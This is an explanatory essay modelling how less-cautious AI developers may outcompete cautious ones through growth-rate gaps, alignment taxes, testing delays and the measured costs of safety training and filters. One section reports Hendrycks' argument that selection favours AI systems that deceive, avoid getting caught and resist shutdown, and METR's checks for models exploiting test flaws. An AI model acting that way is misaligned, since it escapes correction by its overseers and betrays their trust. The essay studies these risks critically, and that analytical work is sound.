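# How fast less-constrained actors outcompete cautious ones: growth models and evidence

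## Who competes, and what losing ground means

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) spend some of their time and money making it less dangerous. They test models before release, train them to refuse some requests, and turn away some customers. A rival that skips some of this work may grow faster, and if it keeps growing faster for long enough, it ends up with most of the revenue, computing power, and influence. Economists have studied this kind of displacement among firms since the mid-twentieth century, and writers on AI have adopted the idea.

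Two hypothetical AI firms are the same size and have equally good models. One tests each new model for six weeks before selling it and prohibits its use for mass surveillance. The other sells each model as soon as training ends, for any lawful purpose. The cautious firm gives up six weeks of sales per model and perhaps a few large contracts, so it has somewhat less to spend on the next model. Without numbers, we can't tell whether this would ruin the firm or barely affect it. We also need to know how big the gap between the two firms must become before the cautious one stops mattering.

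A cautious actor is a firm, country or user that accepts costs, limits or delays to reduce the risk from its AI systems. A less-constrained actor skips some of these, by choice or because its rules are weaker. Caution is a matter of degree, and the same firm can be more cautious in some respects than in others.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is hard to describe with a single label. It has set capability thresholds, including for chemical and biological weapons and for automated AI research, and ties each to security and deployment safeguards. It also refused terms that would have let the US government use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that, in response, President Trump said in February 2026 that he had directed all federal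 agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated it a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, and a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic now warns investors that its reputation may suffer however the case ends, and that customers may delay or forgo purchases.

Anthropic looks less cautious when judged by its pace of development. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the share prospectus that the company will not slow frontier development on its own. On his reading, its core business plan is to have AI speed up the building of better AI, and it expects to lose to rivals if it fails at that. Anthropic is therefore the cautious actor compared with a developer that accepts the Pentagon's terms, but it would be the less-constrained one compared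 with a developer that had stopped training stronger models.

### Growth rate, doubling time and share

An actor's growth rate is the percentage by which it grows in a given period. Growth compounds because each year's percentage also applies to what earlier years added. Doubling time is how long the actor would take to double in size at a steady rate. For modest rates, it is about 70 divided by the percentage, so an actor growing 7% a year doubles in about ten years. AI firms have lately grown much faster. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, a rate that would double revenue in under six months. He still considers it a poor quarter, partly because the company struggled relative to OpenAI and others.

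Share measures how an actor is doing compared with its rivals. It is the actor's fraction of the total being competed for, such as revenue, computing power or output. Suppose the two firms above each start with $10 billion a year in revenue, and the cautious one grows by 80% a year while its rival grows by 100%. The growth gap, which is the less-constrained actor's growth rate minus the cautious actor's, is 20 percentage points. After five years the cautious firm takes in $189 billion and its rival $320 billion, so the cautious firm's share of their joint revenue has fallen from 50% to 37%. If both could keep this up for ten years, its share would fall to 26%, even though its revenue would be about 357 times what it was at the start.

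### The safety tax

The safety tax is the total disadvantage that caution imposes, in money, performance or time. Most of the literature calls it the alignment tax, after alignment, the work of getting an AI system to do what people intend. Jan Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, who worked on that problem at OpenAI, divides the tax by what the developer gives up:

- A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned version of the model.
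- A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment: researchers' time, computing, pay for the people who rate the model's answers.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between a pretrained model, fresh from learning to predict text, and one aligned well enough to release.

In the example, the six weeks are a time-to-deployment tax and the testers' wages are a development tax. If the model also refuses harmless questions because they resemble forbidden ones, that is a performance tax. The lost surveillance contracts do not fit any of these categories well, because they result from a decision about whom to serve and would be lost even if alignment carried no tax. The safety tax still has to include them, because the lost revenue also reduces next year's budget.

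Leike also proposes a way to put a price on lost performance: count the extra computing that the aligned model needs, at the time of use, to get back to the unaligned model's level. If it must answer every question twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of all tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%. (Strictly it is 30% if one of the four attempts replaces the single answer that the model would have given anyway.)

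The tax can be negative when alignment makes a better product, and then the cautious firm has no handicap. Leike reports that most OpenAI customers preferred InstructGPT, a model trained on human feedback to follow instructions, to raw models of similar size, which were hard to get useful work out of. But that comparison leaves out content restrictions and other safety measures, which Leike allows may carry a tax of their own.

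Two years earlier, *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) made nearly the same distinctions, but in terms of how a system compares with its rivals. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build and run, and date-competitive if its makers can finish it about as soon. These categories don't match Leike's taxes exactly. Kokotajlo's cost includes running the system, so a performance tax that a developer makes up for with extra computing becomes a cost disadvantage.

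Kokotajlo's more useful point is that the factors that decide a contest vary. In one of his scenarios, an AI system suddenly improves so fast that its owners gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. A project that takes 100 days longer than its rival then loses, even if its system is twice as capable at half the price. In another scenario, the world economy speeds up over several decades and nobody dominates it. Cost and performance then decide the outcome, and the date is mostly irrelevant. A firm that spends six weeks on testing could therefore lose everything in the sudden scenario, while the same delay could make little difference in the gradual one.

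Leike thinks that the performance tax an AI system can tolerate similarly depends on its use. Where companies sell access to similar models and customers can switch easily, he thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with conservative restrictions, while Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer and were more widely adopted. He notes that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways. For AI systems that do alignment research, he considers a tenfold or even hundredfold tax potentially acceptable, because they don't have to compete for customers.

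### Two senses of being outcompeted

The firm that grew 357-fold while its share halved lost ground in relative terms but gained it in absolute terms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom separates the two in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagines a future population of minds, many of them running on computers, in which some give up leisure, art and perhaps even consciousness to be more productive. They outcompete the minds that keep those things. This could mean that the productive minds gradually obtain everything the others own, until the others run out of resources and die out. Or the others could live on indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while making up an ever smaller fraction of the population and controlling an ever smaller fraction of its wealth.

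Whether absolute size or market share matters more depends on what one wants from the cautious actor. Its employees and lenders care whether it can pay its bills, which depends on absolute size. Its safety research also depends mostly on absolute size, since a laboratory with 500 safety researchers can run the same experiments whether its parent company holds half the market or a twentieth. Influence depends more on share, because a firm with a twentieth of the market will find it hard to set the industry's habits or persuade a government that its way of testing is the normal one. Share also determines how much of the AI in use comes from careful developers. When actors compete for something in fixed supply, such as this year's output of advanced chips, the distinction disappears because a smaller share is a smaller amount.

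If a single careless system could do catastrophic harm to everyone, the danger depends on how many careless systems exist and how capable they are, which neither sense of losing ground quite measures. A cautious firm could hold 90% of the market without removing that danger.

Bostrom would call it a disaster if the slower-growing minds' fraction of the total shrank, even if they kept all their property, because the others would use up resources that might have served better purposes. But he grants that a smaller fraction can be an improvement if the total grows enough, since a tenth of 1,000 is more than half of 100.

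The two senses are also linked in practice, because a loss of share can turn into a loss of everything. Property is only as safe as its enforcement, and Bostrom expects that an immensely powerful group might rob the others outright or get governments to pass laws in its favour. But he also argues that these agents, unlike competing plants or animals, can form alliances, so some of the weaker ones may bargain their way into the winning coalition and be secure from then on.

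A cautious actor can also lose in a way that neither measure captures. Bostrom points out, as part of a case for global coordination, that powers that foresee being outcompeted may scale back the behaviour that puts them at a disadvantage before anyone overtakes them. If the cautious firm drops its six-week test because its rival has none, it may keep both its revenue and its share, but it has still given up its caution.

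### Selection among firms and among AI systems

Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) brought into modern economics the idea that competition selects certain kinds of actor, whatever they intend. Alchian objected to economists' usual assumption that firms maximise profits, because under uncertainty no firm can know which action will do so. He also argued that the assumption is unnecessary, since only firms that make profits survive, whether they made them by calculation or by luck. He pictures thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be.

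Alchian argues that success is relative to actual competitors, not to an ideal: "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". A safety tax on every firm therefore puts none of them behind, and a firm that bears it alone can still come out ahead if it is better at something else. Alchian also shows that chance can produce long runs of success, using a game borrowed from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians toss coins in pairs, and each pair stops once the early winner has lost the lead. After ten years of eight-hour days, a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing by chance. A few good years at one cautious AI firm are therefore weak evidence that caution is no disadvantage, just as the collapse of one reckless firm would be weak evidence that recklessness gives no advantage.

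In 1953, Milton Friedman argued that natural selection among firms helps to justify treating them as profit maximisers. He came closer than Alchian to claiming that survivors are as efficient as they could be, which Alchian did not claim. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) surveys later economists' work on this idea, and the results are mixed. In a model built by Sidney Winter and Richard Nelson, prices are fixed, all firms have access to the same technology, and each funds its expansion from retained earnings. Under these conditions, profit maximisers grow fastest and eventually dominate.

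Different assumptions lead to different results. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner studied firms that maximise the expected value of the dividends they pay. Owners withdraw so much money that a run of bad luck can bankrupt any of these firms, so the policy with the highest expected profit is not the one most likely to keep a firm alive. Blume and Easley themselves let prices respond as firms grow. Which firm is more profitable then depends on how capital is spread among them, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. None of these models includes a safety tax, but they show that the more efficient firm wins only under certain conditions, and that a cautious firm with deep reserves might outlast a more profitable rival.

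In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks extends the argument from firms to AI systems themselves. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes or even reproduction. AI systems vary because developers and users want different things from them, new versions reuse the designs and data of old ones, and people copy the systems that work best. Alchian had likewise treated imitation as the counterpart of heredity in biology.

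Hendrycks then argues that less constrained variants will spread. One company might instruct its AI agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous one might instruct its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so he expects it to do better in general. He predicts that companies that want to beat their rivals will adopt such agents, and that over many rounds the population will shift towards systems that deceive, seek power and resist being switched off. He calls these systems selfish, referring to their behaviour rather than their intentions. He concludes that it would not be enough for some developers to build safe systems, because others would build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

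The argument is weakest in its step from more options to better results. Extra options help only if the gains from using them exceed the losses from fines, lost trust and accidents, and Hendrycks himself lists being useful to the user among the traits that help a system spread. His historical evidence is the move from IBM's chess program Deep Blue, whose rules people could inspect, to neural networks that learn for themselves and nobody fully understands. This is a good example of performance winning over transparency across a whole field, but it doesn't show a cautious developer losing to a careless one.

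Kokotajlo thinks cutting ethical corners probably brings some advantage, but the gain may be small, in which case it matters only where competition is extremely intense. He adds that minor differences in cost and performance can outweigh luck given enough time. Hendrycks would presumably reply that the number of generations is what matters. He expects AI generations to become very short, with several fitting into a few minutes and millions or even billions into a human lifetime. But the speed of the process also depends on the advantage per generation, which he doesn't estimate. A variant that gains 1% on its rival per generation doubles its numbers relative to that rival in about 70 generations, which is about 70 years at one generation a year or ten weeks at one a day.

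## From a gap in growth rates to a gap in share

The arithmetic behind that doubling in 70 generations also applies to firms and countries. We can use it to calculate how long a cautious actor would take to fall to a given share, and how large a growth gap it could have over a given period without falling below that share.

### The two-actor model

Suppose a cautious actor and a less-constrained one each grow at a constant rate, whether in revenue, computing power or anything else that compounds. If the less-constrained actor's annual growth rate is higher by Δ, then after t years the ratio of the cautious actor's size to its rival's has been multiplied by e^(−Δt), where e is about 2.718. Growth common to both cancels out, so it doesn't affect this ratio.

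The formula uses continuously compounded growth rates. To convert a yearly percentage to a continuous rate, we take the natural logarithm of the growth factor. In the earlier example, one firm grew by 80% a year and the other by 100%, so their growth factors are 1.8 and 2. The logarithms are 0.588 and 0.693, which give continuous rates of 58.8% and 69.3% and a gap of 10.5 percentage points instead of 20. When growth is slow, the yearly and continuous rates are nearly equal.

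Share follows from relative size. If s is the cautious actor's share of the joint total, then s/(1 − s) is its size divided by its rival's, which gamblers would call the odds. A share of 25% corresponds to odds of one to three. The logarithm of this ratio, the log-odds of share, falls in a straight line:

log-odds after t years = log-odds at the start − Δt

The share itself changes at the rate

ds/dt = −Δ · s(1 − s)

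This is the two-type case of the replicator equation, which evolutionary theorists use to describe how one type displaces another. The factor s(1 − s) is largest when the two types are equal in size and close to zero when either dominates, so share follows an S-shaped curve. With a 10-point gap in growth rates, a cautious firm with half the market loses 2.5 percentage points of share a year, but one with 90% loses only 0.9. Falling from 90% to 80% would take eight years, while falling from 55% to 45% would take four. A dominant firm could easily mistake the start of a long decline for noise. The log-odds of its share fall at a constant rate, so they are better to plot than the share itself.

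Epidemiologists routinely plot the log-odds of one variant against another. Valaška and Boďová (2026), in *Observation delays can bias inference of selective advantage in evolutionary competition*, did so for the coronavirus variants that replaced one another in the United Kingdom. Through the middle of each wave, the log-odds rose in a roughly straight line, by 0.107 a day for Delta against Alpha and by 0.237 a day for Omicron BA.1 against Delta. At those rates, Delta goes from 10% to 90% of the two variants' combined cases in about 41 days, and BA.1 does so in about 19 days.

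### How long a decline takes

The time to fall from one share to another is the difference in their log-odds divided by the growth gap, Δ. A share of 50% has log-odds of 0 and a share of 10% has log-odds of −2.197, so the fall takes 2.197/Δ years. The table lists the times for this and other falls from 50%.

| Fall in share | Gap of 1 point a year | Gap of 10 points | Gap of 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
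| 50% to 40% | 41 years | 4.1 years | 5 months |
| 50% to 25% | 110 years | 11 years | 1.1 years |
| 50% to 10% | 220 years | 22 years | 2.2 years |
| 50% to 1% | 460 years | 46 years | 4.6 years |

Going from 25% to 10% takes exactly as long as going from 50% to 25%, because each step divides the odds by three.

The formula can be rearranged to give the largest gap an actor can tolerate, which is the difference in log-odds between its present share and the lowest share it can accept, divided by the number of years it has to stay above that minimum. To stay above 25% for ten years from an equal start, the cautious actor can tolerate a gap of 1.099/10, or about 11 points a year in continuously compounded growth. If its rival grows by 100% a year, the cautious actor must therefore grow by at least 79% a year, which the firm that grew by 80% just achieves.

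The threshold depends heavily on the period. The same actor could tolerate a gap of 37 points over three years but only 3.7 over thirty. A developer that expects its government to impose the same tests on everyone within three years can therefore be far more cautious than one that expects to be the only one running them indefinitely.

### Counting in doublings

Caution may reduce an actor's growth rate by a proportion τ rather than by a fixed number of percentage points. If the cautious actor and its rival start at the same size, then while the rival doubles n times, the cautious actor doubles (1 − τ)n times, and its size relative to the rival falls to 2^(−τn). If τ is 10%, the cautious actor doubles nine times while its rival doubles ten times. It is then half its rival's size, and its share has fallen from 50% to 33%.

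How soon this happens depends on how fast everyone is growing. In an economy that grows 3% a year, ten doublings take about 235 years. For firms that double every year, it takes ten years, and at Anthropic's pace in the third quarter of 2026, it would take less than five. The tax is 10% in all three cases, but the growth gap is the tax multiplied by the rival's growth rate, so the same tax produces a larger gap when growth is faster.

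This also makes the tax hard to infer from market shares. *Evaluating the Effects of SARS-CoV-2 Spike Mutation D614G on Transmissibility and Pathogenicity* used a model in which the older form of the virus grows at a rate r and the mutant at r(1 + s), where s is now the mutant's proportional advantage. The slope of the log-odds is rs, so the researchers needed a separate estimate of r to calculate s. Likewise, a cautious AI firm that is losing share quickly may face a heavy tax in a slow-growing market or a light one in a fast-growing market.

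The threshold can also be expressed in doublings. An actor that falls from half the total to a quarter is a third of its rival's size, or 1.58 doublings behind. The largest tax that lets it keep at least a quarter is therefore 1.58/n, where n is the number of times the rival doubles. Over ten years, that is about 16% of its growth rate if the rival doubles every year, and about 8% if the rival doubles every six months. If the rival grows by only 5% a year, it doesn't double even once in that time, so the cautious actor could stop growing and still hold 38% of the total.

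### Level costs, single delays and growth costs

So far we have assumed that caution lowers the growth rate, but much of what cautious actors give up may impose only a level cost, which makes them smaller by a fixed percentage without slowing their growth. For example, if a firm turns away a kind of customer that would have made up 10% of its revenue, but otherwise grows as fast as its rival, it will be 10% smaller than its rival both next year and in twenty years.

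A single delay works like a one-time proportional loss in size, which is larger the faster the actor would have been growing. If growth stops for a period d and then resumes at the old rate g, the actor is left at e^(−gd) times the size it would otherwise have been, and that ratio stays constant. Valaška and Boďová derive this factor for infections that are recorded late. They show that under constant exponential growth such a lag shifts the line of log-odds without changing its slope, and the algebra is the same for a firm that starts late. A six-week stop would leave a firm that doubles every year about 8% smaller than it would have been, and an economy growing at 3% a year about a third of 1% smaller.

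The following table compares the three kinds of cost for a cautious actor that starts level with a rival that doubles every year.

| Kind of cost | Example | Effect on log-odds | Share after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level cost | 10% smaller at every date | Drop by 0.105 once | 47.4% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Single delay | Growth stops for six weeks, once | Drop by 0.080 once | 48.0% | 48.0% | 48.0% |
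| Growth cost | Growth rate 10% lower | Fall by 0.069 every year | 48.3% | 41.4% | 33.3% |

After one year the growth cost looks like the smallest of the three. It overtakes the level cost after about eighteen months, and from then on the difference keeps growing. A year of market data would therefore be a poor guide to which kind of cost a firm faces.

Whether an expense is a level cost or a growth cost can depend on what happens in the next generation of models. If every aligned model performs 10% worse than its unaligned counterpart, the cautious developer stays 10% behind. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike warned that performance taxes could compound if each new generation had a much higher tax than the last. If each generation lost another 10% relative to its rival, the developer would be about a third behind after four generations. Similarly, revenue from the customers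 the firm turned away might have paid for a larger training run, in which case part of the level cost becomes a growth cost.

A single delay causes a fixed loss of share only while growth rates are constant. Suppose two firms follow the same growth path, one six weeks behind the other. The later firm grows at the rate its rival had six weeks earlier. If growth is slowing, that rate is higher than the rival's current rate, so the later firm regains some of its share. If growth is speeding up, that rate is lower, and the later firm keeps losing share even though it delayed only once.

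Valaška and Boďová found a related problem in simulated epidemics where growth slows as people become immune. Different reporting delays for two variants could substantially distort the measured slope while the plot still looked nearly straight. Similarly, a straight line through a few years of AI firms' market shares would not prove that the slope measures a lasting advantage.

### Delays that recur with every model

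The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developers who delay releases for extra testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors. How much they lose depends largely on whether the delay recurs.

Two hypothetical developers start at the same size and double in size with each new generation of models. The rival releases a generation every ten months, while the cautious developer adds two months of testing, so its cycle takes twelve. After five years, the rival has completed six generations and grown 64-fold, while the cautious developer has completed five and grown 32-fold. After ten years, they have grown 4,096-fold and 1,024-fold, and the cautious developer's share of their combined size is 20%.

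The two months of testing reduce its growth rate by one sixth. In general, adding a delay d to a cycle of length T reduces the growth rate by the fraction d/(T + d), regardless of how much each generation adds. A fixed testing period therefore reduces the growth rate by a larger fraction as development speeds up. On a four-month cycle, the same two months would reduce it by a third.

Microbes face a delay of this kind whenever they move to fresh food, because they need time to adjust before they multiply. *Tradeoffs between microbial growth phases lead to frequency-dependent and non-transitive selection* (Manhart, Adkar and Shakhnovich, 2016) models two strains competing over many rounds, each of which starts with fresh food and ends when it runs out. In every round, the strain that starts growing later loses log-odds roughly equal to its extra waiting time multiplied by the growth rate,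 regardless of how long the other strain waits.

Faster growth can make up for the late start if the round lasts long enough. Their formula implies that, where the food allows hundredfold growth, a strain that grows 10% faster can start about 0.6 of a doubling time late and still draw level with its rival. If it starts that late, it wins only if the food allows more growth than that. Testing could likewise make up for the delay it causes if it made the finished product spread faster, for example because customers trusted it more, and if the product stayed on sale long enough.

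Anthropic has recently adopted a one-time delay and a recurring one. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the quality of its alignment. It will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make future models more capable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

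The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the 14-day wait to matter more than the six-week postponement. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the group's median model estimate that the postponement will set back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime and so does most of the company's progress. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If the company kept to the 14-day wait while AI took over more and more of AI research, the wait would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

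Even a recurring wait slows progress less than the formula d/(T + d) suggests. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A 60-day wait after every model delayed it by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The total delay is between two and three times the length of one wait, however many models come out, because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back.

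The fraction d/(T + d) applies in full only when a wait stops work on the next generation. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) distinguishes between blocking a model's release to customers, its use inside the company, and the training of later versions. Its proposal would let training continue, so a developer that adopted it would lose less growth than one that stopped training for the same number of days.

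These estimates measure how much later certain capabilities arrive, not how much share a firm loses when it alone waits. Amodei's yardstick is closer to the second. A firm three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose half its lead if it actually fell six weeks behind schedule, and the rest if the same delay happened with its next model.

### More than two actors

With many actors, each one's share grows or shrinks according to how its growth rate compares with the average:

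dsᵢ/dt = sᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ)

Here sᵢ and gᵢ are the share and growth rate of actor i, and ḡ is the average growth rate, weighted by share. The log of the ratio between any two actors' shares still changes at a constant rate, whatever the others do. But an individual share can rise and then fall, because the average growth rate rises as faster growers gain share.

Suppose three firms grow at continuous rates of 40%, 60% and 80% a year and start with 80%, 15% and 5% of the market. The average growth rate, weighted by share, is 45%, so the middle firm gains share at first. Its share peaks at 27% after about seven years, when the average reaches 60%. By year fifteen its share is down to 13%, and the fastest firm has most of the market. Similarly, a moderately cautious developer could gain share from slower firms for years while a less cautious one was already gaining on it.

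The equation is true by definition when it is written in terms of growth rates. It becomes a theory when economists replace the growth rates with some measure of merit, such as productivity or value for money, and claim that firms with more of it grow faster. The equation then needs another number, the selection strength, which measures how much extra growth a given advantage brings. In *Market Selection in Global Value Chains*, Mundt, Cantner and colleagues (2021) call this version the standard workhorse of evolutionary models of market selection, but report that earlier tests gave it little support. They cite an analysis of firms in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in which productivity accounted for only 14–19% of the variation in sales growth.

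Cantner, Krüger and Söllner (2010), in *Product Quality, Product Price, and Share Dynamics*, tested the theory on products instead of firms. They scored compact cars sold in Germany between 2001 and 2006 by how much engine power, fuel efficiency, luggage space and size a buyer got for the list price. After one year, better value had no clear effect on market share. Over two to four years, cars that offered above-average value tended to gain share, but value, brand and year together explained only 11–13% of the variation in share changes.

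A safety tax that makes an AI product 10% worse value therefore need not produce a growth gap of 10 points, or of any particular size. Mundt and colleagues suggest that the link is weak partly because a firm's success also depends on its suppliers. When they compared industries across 43 countries, the productivity of the whole supply chain explained growth better than that of the final producer. A cautious developer with cheaper chips or electricity might likewise outgrow a less careful rival.

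### What the model leaves out

The straight line requires a constant growth gap. *On the Connection Between Differential Population Growth Rate and Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) traces the result to the geneticist Motoo Kimura, whose model kept each type's fitness fixed. In an epidemic, a variant's advantage changes as immunity builds up, so researchers fit the line to short periods when the advantage hardly changes. When the gap varies, the log-odds fall by the sum of the gap over time. A gap of 30 percentage points a year that lasts two years and then closes would reduce the slower actor's share from 50% to 35%, where it would stay. If growth is self-reinforcing and accelerates, the gap may widen instead.

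The gap in growth rates may also depend on the shares themselves. In Manhart and colleagues' model, a slower-growing strain can survive indefinitely beside a faster one if it starts growing earlier and gets more growth from the same food. The rarer the slower strain becomes, the more its early start helps, until the faster strain stops gaining. A cautious firm might similarly settle at a small but stable share if it had an advantage that grew as its share fell, such as a group of customers who insist on careful testing.

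The model also assumes that the actors don't learn from one another. In practice, a firm that has fallen behind can copy the leader, and copying helps more the further behind it is. The model assumes that the less-constrained actor's growth rate holds without interruption, although the tests it skips might have prevented a ruinous accident. It also assumes that neither side changes its behaviour, although a cautious firm that sees its log-odds fall for several years has an obvious reason to shorten its tests.

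## What caution costs AI developers and deployers

Most of the arithmetic so far has used hypothetical figures for how far caution sets developers back. AI companies and outside researchers have measured several real ones, mostly in 2025 and 2026. The setbacks from safety training and filtering look small or shrinking, and are mostly a fixed proportion. Delay and human review can set developers back much further, because their effects grow as AI progress speeds up.

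### Capability lost and gained in safety training

Safety training can make a model worse at other things. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines this loss, the safety tax, for reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. The tax is J₀ − J₁ if performance falls and zero otherwise, where J₀ and J₁ are the model's reasoning performance before and after safety training. Because improvements count as zero, averaging the tax over many models would overstate the net loss in performance.

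Training a model to reason tends to undo some of its earlier safety training. *Safety Tax* (2025), the best-known measurement, tested the effects of retraining models for safety afterwards. Training on a dataset of plain refusals made the models safer but cut reasoning accuracy by 15.2 percentage points in a DeepSeek model and 14.6 in a model called LIMO. Another safety dataset, SafeChain, reduced accuracy less but also restored less safety.

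Much of that loss may come from the choice of training examples. Developers usually take safety examples from another model or from human writers, whose reasoning style differs from that of the model being trained. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewriting the examples in the model's own style raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% for one dataset and 21.2% for another, compared with ordinary training on the originals, without making the models less safe. The more the examples differed from the model's own style, the more reasoning ability the model lost.

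OpenAI had a similar experience with InstructGPT, its early instruction-following model. Leike reports in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that the first version got worse at some tests of question answering and translation. Mixing some of the original training text back in removed most of the loss. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) finds that in later work, too, the remedies help but a slight loss remains.

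The survey defines the safety tax as something that safety training "inevitably" imposes, which rules out a negative tax. Yet Leike notes that alignment training sometimes raises scores on several benchmarks. In OpenAI's tests, people on average preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of the raw GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Computing per word is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the aligned model needed less than 1% as much.

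That is strong evidence that alignment can make a model more useful, but most of this benefit doesn't give cautious developers a competitive advantage. A less-constrained developer would also train its model to follow instructions, and would leave out only the refusals and other restrictions. Both developers would therefore get most of the negative tax, and the cautious developer's disadvantage would come only from the restrictions.

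### Turning lost accuracy into extra computing

Leike measures lost performance by the extra computing needed to make up for it, so a model that must always answer twice carries a 100% tax. A 15-point drop in accuracy can carry a much smaller tax. Suppose safety training lowers a model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 75% to 60%, and an automatic checker can detect wrong answers. If each new attempt also has a 60% chance of success, the developer can recover the 15 points by retrying a quarter of all problems, since 60% of 25% is 15%. The tax is then 25%, plus the computing the checker uses.

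Retrying works only if the model sometimes succeeds. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If safety training turns a task the model sometimes solves into one it never solves, retrying will not restore the lost performance.

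Such a loss is a growth cost rather than a level cost if it gets bigger with each generation of models. These studies can't show whether it does, because they compare a model with itself before and after training.

According to the forum LessWrong, the researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two ways to deal with an alignment tax. Developers and governments can accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it until it is easy to accept. Researchers have made a good deal of progress on reducing the tax for safety training.

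### Filters and refused requests

Many developers also run separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. These filters use computing power on every request and block some harmless ones.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that block attempts to extract dangerous information, such as information about chemical weapons. The filters increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%, which is a 23.7% tax in Leike's terms. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary customer traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal per 260 requests.

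A year later, both the extra computing and the refusals had fallen sharply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes a system in which one filter screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second filter that needs more computing. The system used one fortieth of the computing of the paper's baseline, a single filter. If that baseline used about as much computing as the 2025 filters, the extra computing is now around 1%. The new system refused 0.05% of customer traffic.

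Both are level costs. Filtering increases the computing needed for each answer by a fixed proportion. If the increase is 23.7%, the same computers can serve about 19% fewer answers. Refusals are harder to express as a computing cost, because a customer whose request the filter blocks can't get the answer by paying for more computing. Refusals presumably cluster among people with legitimate work in biology, chemistry or security, so the product could be much worse for them than the average of one blocked request in 2,000 suggests.

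### The cost of development and testing

The most specific estimate of what safety measures cost to develop is an old guess by Leike that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of that paid for people and software, and improving a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken about the same effort. A fixed effort becomes a smaller fraction of training costs as those costs grow, though Leike expected developers to spend more on aligning their more expensive models.

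The time needed also fell. OpenAI took about nine months to collect examples, train GPT-3 on them, collect human ratings and run the final evaluations. By late 2022, the company could produce "a pretty good model" within three months by reusing data and code. Leike warned against assuming this trend will continue, because the same methods will stop working once models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate.

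Future AI systems might do much of the alignment work themselves. Leike gives an example in which the computing for this work would cost 1% of a new model's development budget if the AI doing it had no alignment tax, and only 11% even if it had a 1,000% tax. Whether spending a steady 11% on safety slows a developer's growth or just leaves the developer somewhat smaller depends on how much additional spending improves its models.

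Testing before release costs little compared with a leading developer's revenue. METR's assessment of Anthropic in 2026 took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is a little over half a year of one person's work. Even at a generous $1 million per person per year, the work would cost less than Anthropic took in every five minutes during the third quarter. This excludes the time Anthropic's own staff spent giving about fifteen interviews and providing internal data.

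Calendar time is the scarcer resource. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure how long a task a new model can handle. Its staff set up access and choose the software that gives the model its tools, then run the model six times on each task. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but the test systems break and some tasks need fixing. Several people then check suspicious runs for signs that the model exploited a flaw in the test. Faster computers would therefore shorten the process only slightly.

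A developer runs many such evaluations for each release. Google's safety report for one of its models, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), is more than 90 pages long and covers weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. It includes tests by outside organisations. If teams run these tests at the same time, the delay is only as long as the slowest test, and starting on early versions of the model can shorten it further.

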